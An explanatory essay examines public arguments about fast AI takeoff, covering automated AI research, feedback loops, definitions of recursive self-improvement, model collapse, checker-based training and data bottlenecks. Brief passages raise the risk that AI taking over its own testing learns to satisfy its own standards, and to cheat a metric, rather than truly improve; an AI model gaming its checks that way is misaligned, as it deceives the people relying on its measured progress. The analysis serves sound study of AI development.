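# Mismatched mechanisms in public arguments for and against fast AI takeoff

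## How AI could speed up AI progress, and how an argument can miss

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities advance as much in months or less as they previously did in years. People usually call it an intelligence explosion when AI's own contribution to AI research drives it. Public arguments about whether a fast takeoff is coming often address different mechanisms. One person says that AI cannot speed up suddenly because a chip factory takes years to build. Another expects AI to find better algorithms and run them on chips already in data centres. Both can be right about the mechanism they describe, because an algorithm that needs no new chips doesn't have to wait for a factory, even if it doesn't make the factory faster to build.

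*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. The 22 authors expect AI to automate most of the work of AI research and development (R&D) within a few years, and possibly all of it. They argue that this could compress years of advances into months or less, through better software alone. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that build leading models. Some of them therefore see the work up close and have a stake in how others see it. They caution that the evidence is preliminary and partly indirect, and that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that an explosion would need.

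### Four mechanisms

AI can speed up AI progress through at least four mechanisms: data, algorithms, automated researchers and hardware. They differ in what AI produces and in how long the benefit takes to reach the next system.

AI can produce examples for models to learn from. In mathematics and programming, a model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check picks out the ones that succeed, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Models can also write new exercises and build the simulated settings in which other models practise. This can improve a model quickly, because further training of a finished model may take only days. But the method depends on checking being quick and easy, and Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may have to wait for slower and noisier feedback from the real world.

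Algorithms are the recipes for training and running a model. AI can look for a quicter way to multiply matrices, or for a training procedure that gets the same result with less computing. Such improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that it takes less training compute (computing power) to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A more efficient way of running models helps almost at once, since the same chips can then run more copies. A better training recipe helps only after someone has trained a new model with it, which takes about three months for a leading model according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study from the Oxford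 research institute Forethought.

With automated researchers, AI picks the question, writes the code, runs the experiment and judges the result. When AI only searches for algorithms, people still set up the search and decide what is worth searching for. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The chips can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. Research might not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, since many of them might duplicate each other's work. An improved system can start work almost as soon as it is trained, so training is the main delay.

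Hardware is the slowest of the four because a new chip design takes many months to reach data centres in quantity and a new factory takes years. AI can produce better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and robots could eventually build and staff the factories. More computing power then helps with everything else.

In practice the mechanisms overlap, because automated researchers would produce data, algorithms and chip designs. Evidence about one mechanism still does not carry over to another. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the computation a model requires has two parts, and AI is good at reducing only one of them. Once that part is small, reducing it further hardly changes the total. Similarly, if a piece of low-level code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double the output. An AI that is superb at one kind of optimisation could therefore cause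 a spurt of progress and still be far from doing a researcher's job.

### Three loops

A mechanism becomes a feedback loop when the improved AI helps make the next improvement. Forethought distinguishes three loops, one for software and two for hardware. The software loop covers everything except chips, including data, algorithms and the automated staff of an AI company. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories. Forethought expects automation to reach software first and production last, and the earlier loops to continue after the later ones start.

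It also gives rough odds that progress would keep accelerating once AI has taken over the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation: about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. The odds are therefore lowest for the software loop, which could cause an explosion within months, and highest for the full loop, which is slower because it depends on factories.

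Forecasters are divided in the same way. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two camps. People who expect a faster takeoff rely mainly on the algorithmic loop and foresee an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who expect a slower one rely on chips and robots and foresee an acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The two people at the start of this section could belong to these camps.

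Forethought calls its choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and notes that data generation could count as a separate loop. This finer division is useful for analyzing public arguments. For example, if AI-written text degrades the training data of later models, that weakens the case for faster progress through data generation but doesn't affect the case for faster progress through better matrix multiplication algorithms.

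### The step that Good skipped

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this argument relies on repetition, with the first AI creating the second, the second creating the third, and so on.

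Machines that repeatedly design better machines won't necessarily do so faster each time. Suppose a machine needs a year to design a successor twice as good at research. If the next improvement is equally hard, the successor finds it in six months. If it is three times as hard, the successor needs eighteen months, so the series slows down even though each machine is better than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good by name, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short.

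Once AI does all the research on AI software, better software lets the same number of chips run more or better AI researchers, which supply the next round of research effort. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, with the number of chips held constant. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows, although it need not stop. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Even if progress starts to accelerate, r can drop as the software approaches its limits, so the acceleration may not last.

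Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues list. Compute and data may also run short, some tasks may resist automation, and processes such as training runs take time whoever is in charge of them. Ord concentrates on the last of these. The generation time is the time that one trip around the loop takes, and Ord explains it with a microphone standing 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl does not grow smoothly. It climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI the steps can last months, and a loop with a three-month step turns only four times a year however large the gain on each turn. (Growth to infinity, which some economic models allow, would require the step to shrink towards zero.)

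In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop's strength depends on how much AI adds to research effort, how much that effort improves algorithms, and how much better algorithms raise capabilities. These quantities multiply, so a single weak one can hold back the whole loop. The researchers measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much faster engineers work with AI suggest the gain is now about 9% per point, and it has been rising. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

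### From one program to a company of AI researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), used it to describe improvement within a single program. The program would understand its own code, rewrite the parts it thinks with, and use the better version to rewrite them again. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, gives the example of a system that notices its working memory is too small for research and edits it directly. The system would benefit from the change without a long training run. Yudkowsky concluded that a fast takeoff would almost certainly follow.

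Today's models do not fit that description, because their abilities lie in an enormous set of numbers adjusted by training, and a model has no special insight into how they work. It may detect that its memory is poor without being able to identify a way to improve it. As Lermen describes it, automated research might consist mostly of curating data, tuning settings and improving training environments, possibly for a model other than the one doing the work. In this scenario, a company runs a very large number of AI researchers and replaces them with better ones after each round of training.

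This weakens the case for fast progress in some ways and strengthens it in another. Each cycle of the loop is no longer nearly instant, and the AI no longer has insight into its own workings, but there are now millions of workers. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially. Yudkowsky's near-certainty no longer follows, though, so anyone who wants to keep it needs a new argument based on returns and delays.

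Objections can fall behind in the same way. In the November essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly the "self" is. Salvaggio also uses the image of a microphone and a loudspeaker, but to make a point about noise: a closed loop with nothing to redirect it echoes itself until the sound breaks apart. Salvaggio adds that AI agents are many copies with the same training, and that useful amplification needs varied input.

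That is a reasonable worry about a program that has only its own code to work with, but a company's AI researchers also run experiments. These give them information that no model made up, such as whether a new training recipe lowers the error rate. Staff can also bring in new problems and buy new data. The model that improves need not be the one that did the work, so AI can keep improving AI without any lasting "self", much as a university department can train its own replacements. Copies that all think alike would still waste effort, which is a reason to expect lower, but not zero, returns from a large AI workforce.

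Another part of the essay does address the modern picture. Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI models the questions behind unpublished papers, without the papers, and had the human researchers grade the results. The models could build the experimental code but did badly at nearly everything else, and they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly become fruitless. This is direct evidence about automated researchers, the mechanism the software loop most depends on. But the experiment tested models from mid-2026, and Chan and colleagues forecast the next few years, so the weakness would have to last through several generations of models to refute their forecast.

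### What people mean by RSI

The term recursive self-improvement (RSI) has stayed in use longer than the picture it came from, and it now has several meanings. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects quotations from Good in 1965 to Jack Clark in 2026. Most of the terms in the collection appear only once, but RSI caught on. According to the METR note, some people, including Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI to better AI. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others require full autonomy.

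Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI strictly, as a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company adds, "We are not there yet." Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and even cases where the gains soon stop. Anthropic is therefore already engaged in RSI by Ord's definition but not by its own, although the two don't disagree about what happens inside the company. Clark, who works at Anthropic, has used both a "maximalist" sense, close to the company's, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI labs merely compounds. The post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* instead separates "easy" RSI, in which AI researchers replace human ones, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals. That is roughly the difference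 between what Anthropic describes and Yudkowsky's program.

Writers also use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress within months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A proof that infinite growth is impossible would rule out the second but not the first. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues base their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or chips.

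### Fast progress without feedback

AI progress could also be fast without feedback. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen describe several ways this could happen. A developer with impressive models could raise money and suddenly buy many more chips, which existing factories could supply in part by making fewer chips for phones. Or one large algorithmic advance could make a series of further gains easy, as seems to have happened in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Neither case requires AI to have done any of the research. In an intermediate case, automation gives software progress a one-time speedup that isn't self-sustaining but is large enough to take AI quickly past a dangerous level of capability. This is in tension with the view of Chan and colleagues that a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration,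 since a large enough one-time speedup might produce years of progress in months and then fade. A fast takeoff therefore couldn't be ruled out by proving that the feedback loop fades, and a year of very fast progress would not prove that a loop is at work.

### Three questions to ask of an argument

Readers can find most mismatches by asking what is being claimed, which mechanism has to work or fail for the claim to be true, and which mechanism the evidence is about. If the last two answers differ, the evidence does not support the claim, although the claim may be true for other reasons.

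According to the argument from chip factories, AI cannot speed up suddenly. That is true only if the software loop fails, but the evidence is about chip production. The argument would also have to include the premise that software progress itself requires an ever larger stock of chips, for instance to run experiments. Chan and colleagues treat that as an open question with mixed evidence. So there is a serious version of the argument, but it depends on what research needs and hardly at all on how long factories take to build.

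People who expect a fast takeoff can make the same mistake in reverse, by using evidence about the slower hardware loop to predict an explosion within a year. 80,000 Hours judges that the hardware loop has stronger evidence behind it than the algorithmic one, but much of that evidence comes from decades of progress in chips. Predicting an explosion that soon requires evidence about how much progress software research produces when the number of chips stays the same.

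An argument can also use the right mechanism but fail to address the claim in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms while changing little in most offices. In that case, slow progress in office work would not show that the loop of AI improving AI is weak, nor would a strong loop show that the economy is about to take off.

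## The objection that models trained on AI output get worse

A popular argument against fast takeoff is that AI cannot improve itself because models get worse when they train on text written by models, an effect researchers call model collapse. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) is a typical example. According to the article, "the most likely outcome is what is called model collapse" rather than superintelligence, and only a constant supply of human data prevents it. IBTimes UK's *Can AI Truly Self-Improve?* drew a similar conclusion from the best-known experiment on the subject and quoted the computer scientist Hany Farid, who compares the process to inbreeding.

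Hackaday based its article on *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026). The paper's current version makes a more careful claim than the article: "The lesson is not that synthetic data are intrinsically destructive." Synthetic data is training data that models produce, and whether it helps or harms depends on what happens between one model's output and the next model's training.

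### The experiment behind the objection

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and had it generate another, and so on for nine generations. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained only on artificial text, while in the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

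The researchers tested every generation on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations trained without any original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. With 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. Even the worst-affected models still predicted Wikipedia better than the model did before fine-tuning.

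The text itself changed more. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Because the models often repeated themselves, the researchers tried penalising repetition, but this made later generations even worse.

### Why copies of copies lose variety

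A bell curve shows part of the mechanism. If you draw 100 numbers at random from the curve, fit a new bell curve to them, and repeat the process from each new curve, the curves get narrower on average. Each fitted curve takes its centre from the sample, and the 100 numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the centre of the curve they came from. The fitted curve's variance, the average squared distance from its centre, is therefore 1% too small on average. Each round loses another 1%, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37% of the original.

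Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the curve collapses even with this correction. A few very wide curves keep the average variance constant, while the typical curve still narrows by about 1% a round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends looking at single runs because a developer trains one series of models and doesn't get the average of thousands.

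How fast diversity is lost depends on the size of the sample. Zenil and colleagues derive the same rule for a list of words: each round of resampling removes, on average, 1/N of the diversity, where N is the number of samples. That is 1% for 100 samples and almost nothing for trillions of tokens. Rare words tend to disappear first. Under Suresh and colleagues' formulas, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whereas a word that occurs 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

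Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude from a model of this kind that people could train trillions of language models before noticing total collapse setting in. That is probably too reassuring, because the calculation includes only sampling noise. OPT-125m got visibly worse within nine generations, much sooner than one would expect from sampling noise alone. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Their method of generating text, which searches for highly probable continuations, may also have made the text less varied.

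### Keeping the original data

In the harsher version of the Nature experiment, each new dataset replaces the old one. Real developers have little reason to throw away their human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained series of small language models from scratch on children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset as large as the first. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with every generation. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the starting data was itself synthetic.)

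They also worked out the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the hundredth model has 100 times the error of the first. If data accumulates, the output of round i makes up only 1/i of the training set and adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model however many rounds follow.

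Accumulating data worked less well for image models that generated faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. Even in the mathematical analysis that favours accumulation, later models are somewhat worse than the first. Keeping the old data therefore answers the claim that AI must get worse, but it doesn't explain how AI could get better.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers say a model has collapsed if its error is any higher than it would have been with only real data, while others require the error to grow without limit over the generations.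 In one experiment, the error of a series of image models doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

For a fast takeoff, the relevant comparison is between a model and its predecessor. A model trained partly on AI text could be worse than one trained on an equal amount of human text and still be better than the model before it. The strictest definition of collapse would include this case, even though AI would be improving.

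Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error under realistic conditions, because developers filter their data and keep the old text. They do expect models to lose some rare facts and styles, and they leave open how much. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their view of it is not independent. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also describes large-scale evidence from practical training as limited. Even so, a company whose new model turns out worse can delete it and go back to the old version, as one reader commented under the Hackaday article.

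### Adding a checker

To improve by training on its own output, a model needs some way to separate the good output from the bad. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which an ordinary program can also calculate, so the model's answers are easy to check. The model's default answer was right (within 1%) for 20.2% of matrices. When the model produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices. But the model often failed to pick out a right answer when it had produced one, and the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2% of matrices.

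The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers was worse than the first, even though it had 50 times as many examples to learn from. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers before training, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the first.

The checker doesn't have to be perfect. In a simplified mathematical setting with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues find that training succeeds as long as right answers outnumber wrong ones among those that pass. Suppose a model is wrong 80% of the time, and the checker passes every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 20 right and 8 wrong would pass, so training would succeed in this setting.

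But a more capable model isn't automatically a better checker. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but when Feng and colleagues used it to select among Llama-2's summaries, it did about as well as random selection. Llama-2 did better at selecting from its own summaries, and the model trained on those selections beat the original. The process also brought in new information from outside, because the summaries covered a larger pool of real news articles than Llama-2 had first trained on.

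A checker with a systematic error passes that error on to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, repeated training on checked data improves the model at first but eventually pulls it towards the checker's estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the gains level off and may reverse. In a test with handwritten digits, they started with an image model trained on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on its own filtered output, it drew digits about as sharp as those of a model trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, the digits deteriorated. But when the checker is a stronger model, this method only helps the weaker model catch up and can't advance the best AI.

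The most optimistic mathematical result assumes a checker that measures errors exactly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that repeated training can then shrink the influence of the model's initial error by a constant factor each round. The checker has to be strict relative to the randomness in the model's answers. Some extra randomness can help, because the checker can only select better answers if the model sometimes departs from its usual ones. Stricter checking doesn't always help, since it leaves fewer examples to learn from. When training adjusts only some of the model's parameters, the error can fall and then rise as the checker becomes stricter. These proofs are about fitting straight lines, so they are at best a guide to how large language models behave.

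### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

The main use of checkers in today's leading models is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check with little computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the method in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The clearest example is an experimental version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model already trained on ordinary text and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

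Training starts with a problem with a known answer or a programming task with tests. The model makes a group of attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning. A simple program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one or running its code against the tests. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.) If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25. The right attempts are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. The improved model then makes the next round of attempts.

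If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt scores above average, so the model learns nothing. Someone or something therefore has to supply problems that the model solves only some of the time, which is a separate constraint from model collapse.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during a training phase in which the model wrote all the reasoning it learned from. Training on AI output therefore does not always make models worse.

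Plain copying would not have produced the gain. Zenil and colleagues point out that a model trained to reproduce another model's output does best at that task when the match is exact. If the original solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, so does a perfect copy. An imperfect copy will differ from the original, but nothing in the copying favors changes that improve the answers. The checker does favor such changes, because it scores answers by a standard that does not depend on the probability the model assigns to them.

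Zenil and colleagues accept that computation cannot create information about the world, but not that a checker, being only a computer program, therefore cannot help a model improve. The factors of a large number are implicit in the number, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of work. Similarly, a proof checker adds no new facts about the world, but it shows which of a model's arguments are valid, so the model can learn from them. Other checks, such as timing a program on a real chip, do add new facts because they are small experiments.

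Zenil and colleagues still have a more serious objection than the one in the Hackaday article. A fixed test is enough for a fixed task, but an intelligence explosion, as people usually imagine it, also requires AI to take on new kinds of problems and improve the tests themselves. As AI takes over more of the testing, there is a greater risk that it gets better at satisfying its own standards and worse at anything else. Their argument doesn't rule out an explosion, but anyone who predicts one has to explain how the tests would stay reliable.

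### AlphaGo Zero and the opposite mistake

Supporters of fast takeoff sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating success with a perfect checker as evidence about tasks that have none. The usual example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* offers it to readers who find Good's self-improving machine far-fetched. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It played against itself millions of times and within days surpassed the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. This result doesn't show that AI can do without human data on tasks that lack a perfect checker.

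But Go has an exact rule for who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could play any number of games and score each one correctly with very little computation. No such rule determines whether a business plan is sound or a research question is worth a year's work. A Go program can also start from nothing, because one side wins even when both play at random. A language model that produced random tokens would almost never write a valid proof, so there would be no success to reinforce. R1-Zero could learn from its own attempts because its earlier training on text had already made some of them good.

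Scientific American says that today's systems still depend on people to decide which changes count as real progress. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a model can far exceed human examples where results can be checked exactly, but it is weak evidence about how much of AI research can be checked that way.

### What an argument about synthetic data has to specify

Anyone making an argument about synthetic data should first say what checks the data and how often the check is wrong. Experiments in which models get worse after training on unchecked AI output are evidence about careless web scraping, but they are little evidence about a company that discards failed attempts. An optimist who relies on one model to judge another has to show that the judge's errors don't build up over many rounds.

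The objection also has to be specific to a domain, and for the software loop the most important domain is AI research. Chan and colleagues consider this domain favourable because AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. That is most convincing for changes that can be tested in a short experiment, such as faster code. A pessimist could argue that the most valuable ideas can be tested only in expensive training runs, or that no test can show which questions are worth asking. This would be a much better argument than model collapse because it concerns the checks that automated researchers would depend on.

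Finally, DeepSeek's own results give some reason to doubt that the skill transfers to tasks without a checker. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added selected examples and further training to produce the finished R1. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that even within school mathematics, training on synthetic data can strengthen the skills a model is already good at and weaken the others. For Chan and colleagues, the key question about data is how far learning from checked attempts transfers. One could test this for AI research by training a model only on checked mathematics and code, then measuring whether it has become better at choosing which experiments to run.

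## The objection that AI cannot automate its own supply of data

A model that learns from checked attempts needs problems to attempt and a way to check each answer. People currently produce much of this material. AI companies pay programmers, doctors and former bankers to write exercises, demonstrate their work and build simulated workplaces in which a model can practise. Many sceptics of fast takeoff think AI won't be able to take over this work soon. If they are right, people will limit the speed of the software loop, however quickly AI writes code.

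The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to lean towards this view. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that he suspected AI would need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts at work) in every field. By November he had changed his mind, and one of the objections he then had to answer was about data.

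### Patel's targets and Wu's objection

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He starts from mathematics, where AI went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He grants that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions, but he thinks AI research depends on this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, and a solved problem often matters because of the theory it leads to. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and it can use the recipe without knowing why it works. He therefore expects persistent trial and error on well-defined problems to achieve more in AI research than in mathematics.

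Cindy Wu objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it." Someone has to turn a vague aim, such as good judgement, into a score that a model can't raise by cheating, and then build the data and settings where the model can practise. Wu considers this most of the work of making general AI and thinks Patel "elides the hard problem by saying AI will just automate data."

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, splits the objection into the questions of whether good measures of general progress exist and whether AI can produce the data that makes models better at them. His main example of a good measure is held-out loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has never seen. A program can calculate it, and it is hard to game as long as the text stays out of the model's training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting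 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

But held-out loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Patel's clearest metric therefore misses much of the progress Wu is asking about.

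His other, broader suggestions include measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, and testing whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. A model would need real ability to do well on either. But a test can only measure whether a model has improved, and Wu also asked where the material to improve it would come from. The relativity test would also require training a new model from scratch on old texts for each method that researchers wanted to compare.

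Patel has a better answer, which is that learning methods spread beyond the task people developed them for. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works for generating images. They first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. AI might therefore find a method that improves its judgement in law or biology without having a good measure of judgement in either.

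This leaves open how new targets are chosen. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?") on a podcast in which Patel spoke with three AI researchers. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, distinguished research that optimises a clear goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. His example was the move from DeepMind's attempt to reach intelligence through games to Alec Radford's decision to train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Radford's decision came from human intuition, and O'Neill doubts that optimising the earlier goal would have led to it. Patel's targets could support a great deal of progress within one approach to AI, but Wu's objection still applies to moving to the next approach.

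### Where the gains from data came from

Patel replies to the second half of the objection that people who know only machine learning already do most of the work of improving data. His evidence is a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, published by Dwarkesh Podcast as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Han and Patel chose a public dataset and a public training recipe, which includes the model's architecture and training settings. They trained small models with combinations of the two, tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score. The newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7.

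The computing savings from the new dataset and the new recipe evidently overlap, so these figures don't divide the progress neatly. If the savings were independent, a model with both would need 44 times less computing. Han and Patel measured both together and found a saving of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. They still call the gains mostly independent, because the effects on test scores roughly add up.

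The data gains came mainly from better selection. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset builders started from scrapes of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. This work doesn't require doctors or lawyers, and Greenblatt pointed out to Han and Patel that automated researchers could do much of it by experiment, training models on different selections and keeping what works.

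Patel's spoken reply goes further than the study. He attributes the improvement in datasets to better filtering and better synthetic data, but he and Han did not investigate synthetic data or data written by experts. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same crawl of the web, and they describe such curation as "consumption of a finite stock."

Han and Patel's results also depend on their choice of test. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did much worse than the 2019 selection of Reddit links. They suspect that much of this specialised material didn't help with general multiple-choice questions. The same test would show little benefit from expert data even if a leading model needed exactly that data.

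The models were also tiny. The largest training run used 10^19 calculations, about 1/30,000 of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste, and some algorithms help only at larger scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to such algorithms. Data could therefore account for a smaller share of progress at the leading companies than in Han's experiment.

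### Two kinds of better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Millidge had proposed a very similar experiment, training old and new architectures on old and new data to see where the gains come from. He expected most of them to come from the data. His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model that is far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. He attributed almost all of the difference to a larger dataset that was much more closely matched to the skills people test. He called the argument "theoretically just vibes" and offered no detailed evidence for it.

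Han and Millidge mean different things by data, so Han's result is not the confirmation it appears to be. Han measured the selection of web pages. Millidge also meant synthetic mathematics and code, questions and worked reasoning from paid experts, and exact copies of websites such as Airbnb in which AI agents practise. He noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. The amount of this data that AI systems need made him expect AI to take somewhat longer, because a system that needs so much seems to lack something basic about learning.

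Both sides can therefore accept that progress comes mostly from data. If the gains come from filtering web pages and generating exercises, automated researchers could produce them faster, which supports Patel. The sceptics have the stronger case if the gains come from what experts know but have never written down, because even a company with millions of automated researchers would have to ask the experts. Han's study is evidence about filtering, so it can't show which kind of data matters most for today's leading models.

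### When human text runs short

A simpler version of the objection is that the text will run out. Chan and colleagues cite a projection by Villalobos and colleagues that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on ever larger collections of human text. It is a weaker objection to the software loop, in which progress means getting the same capability from less computing and data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that researchers can run more experiments without more text, because every experiment can use the same data.

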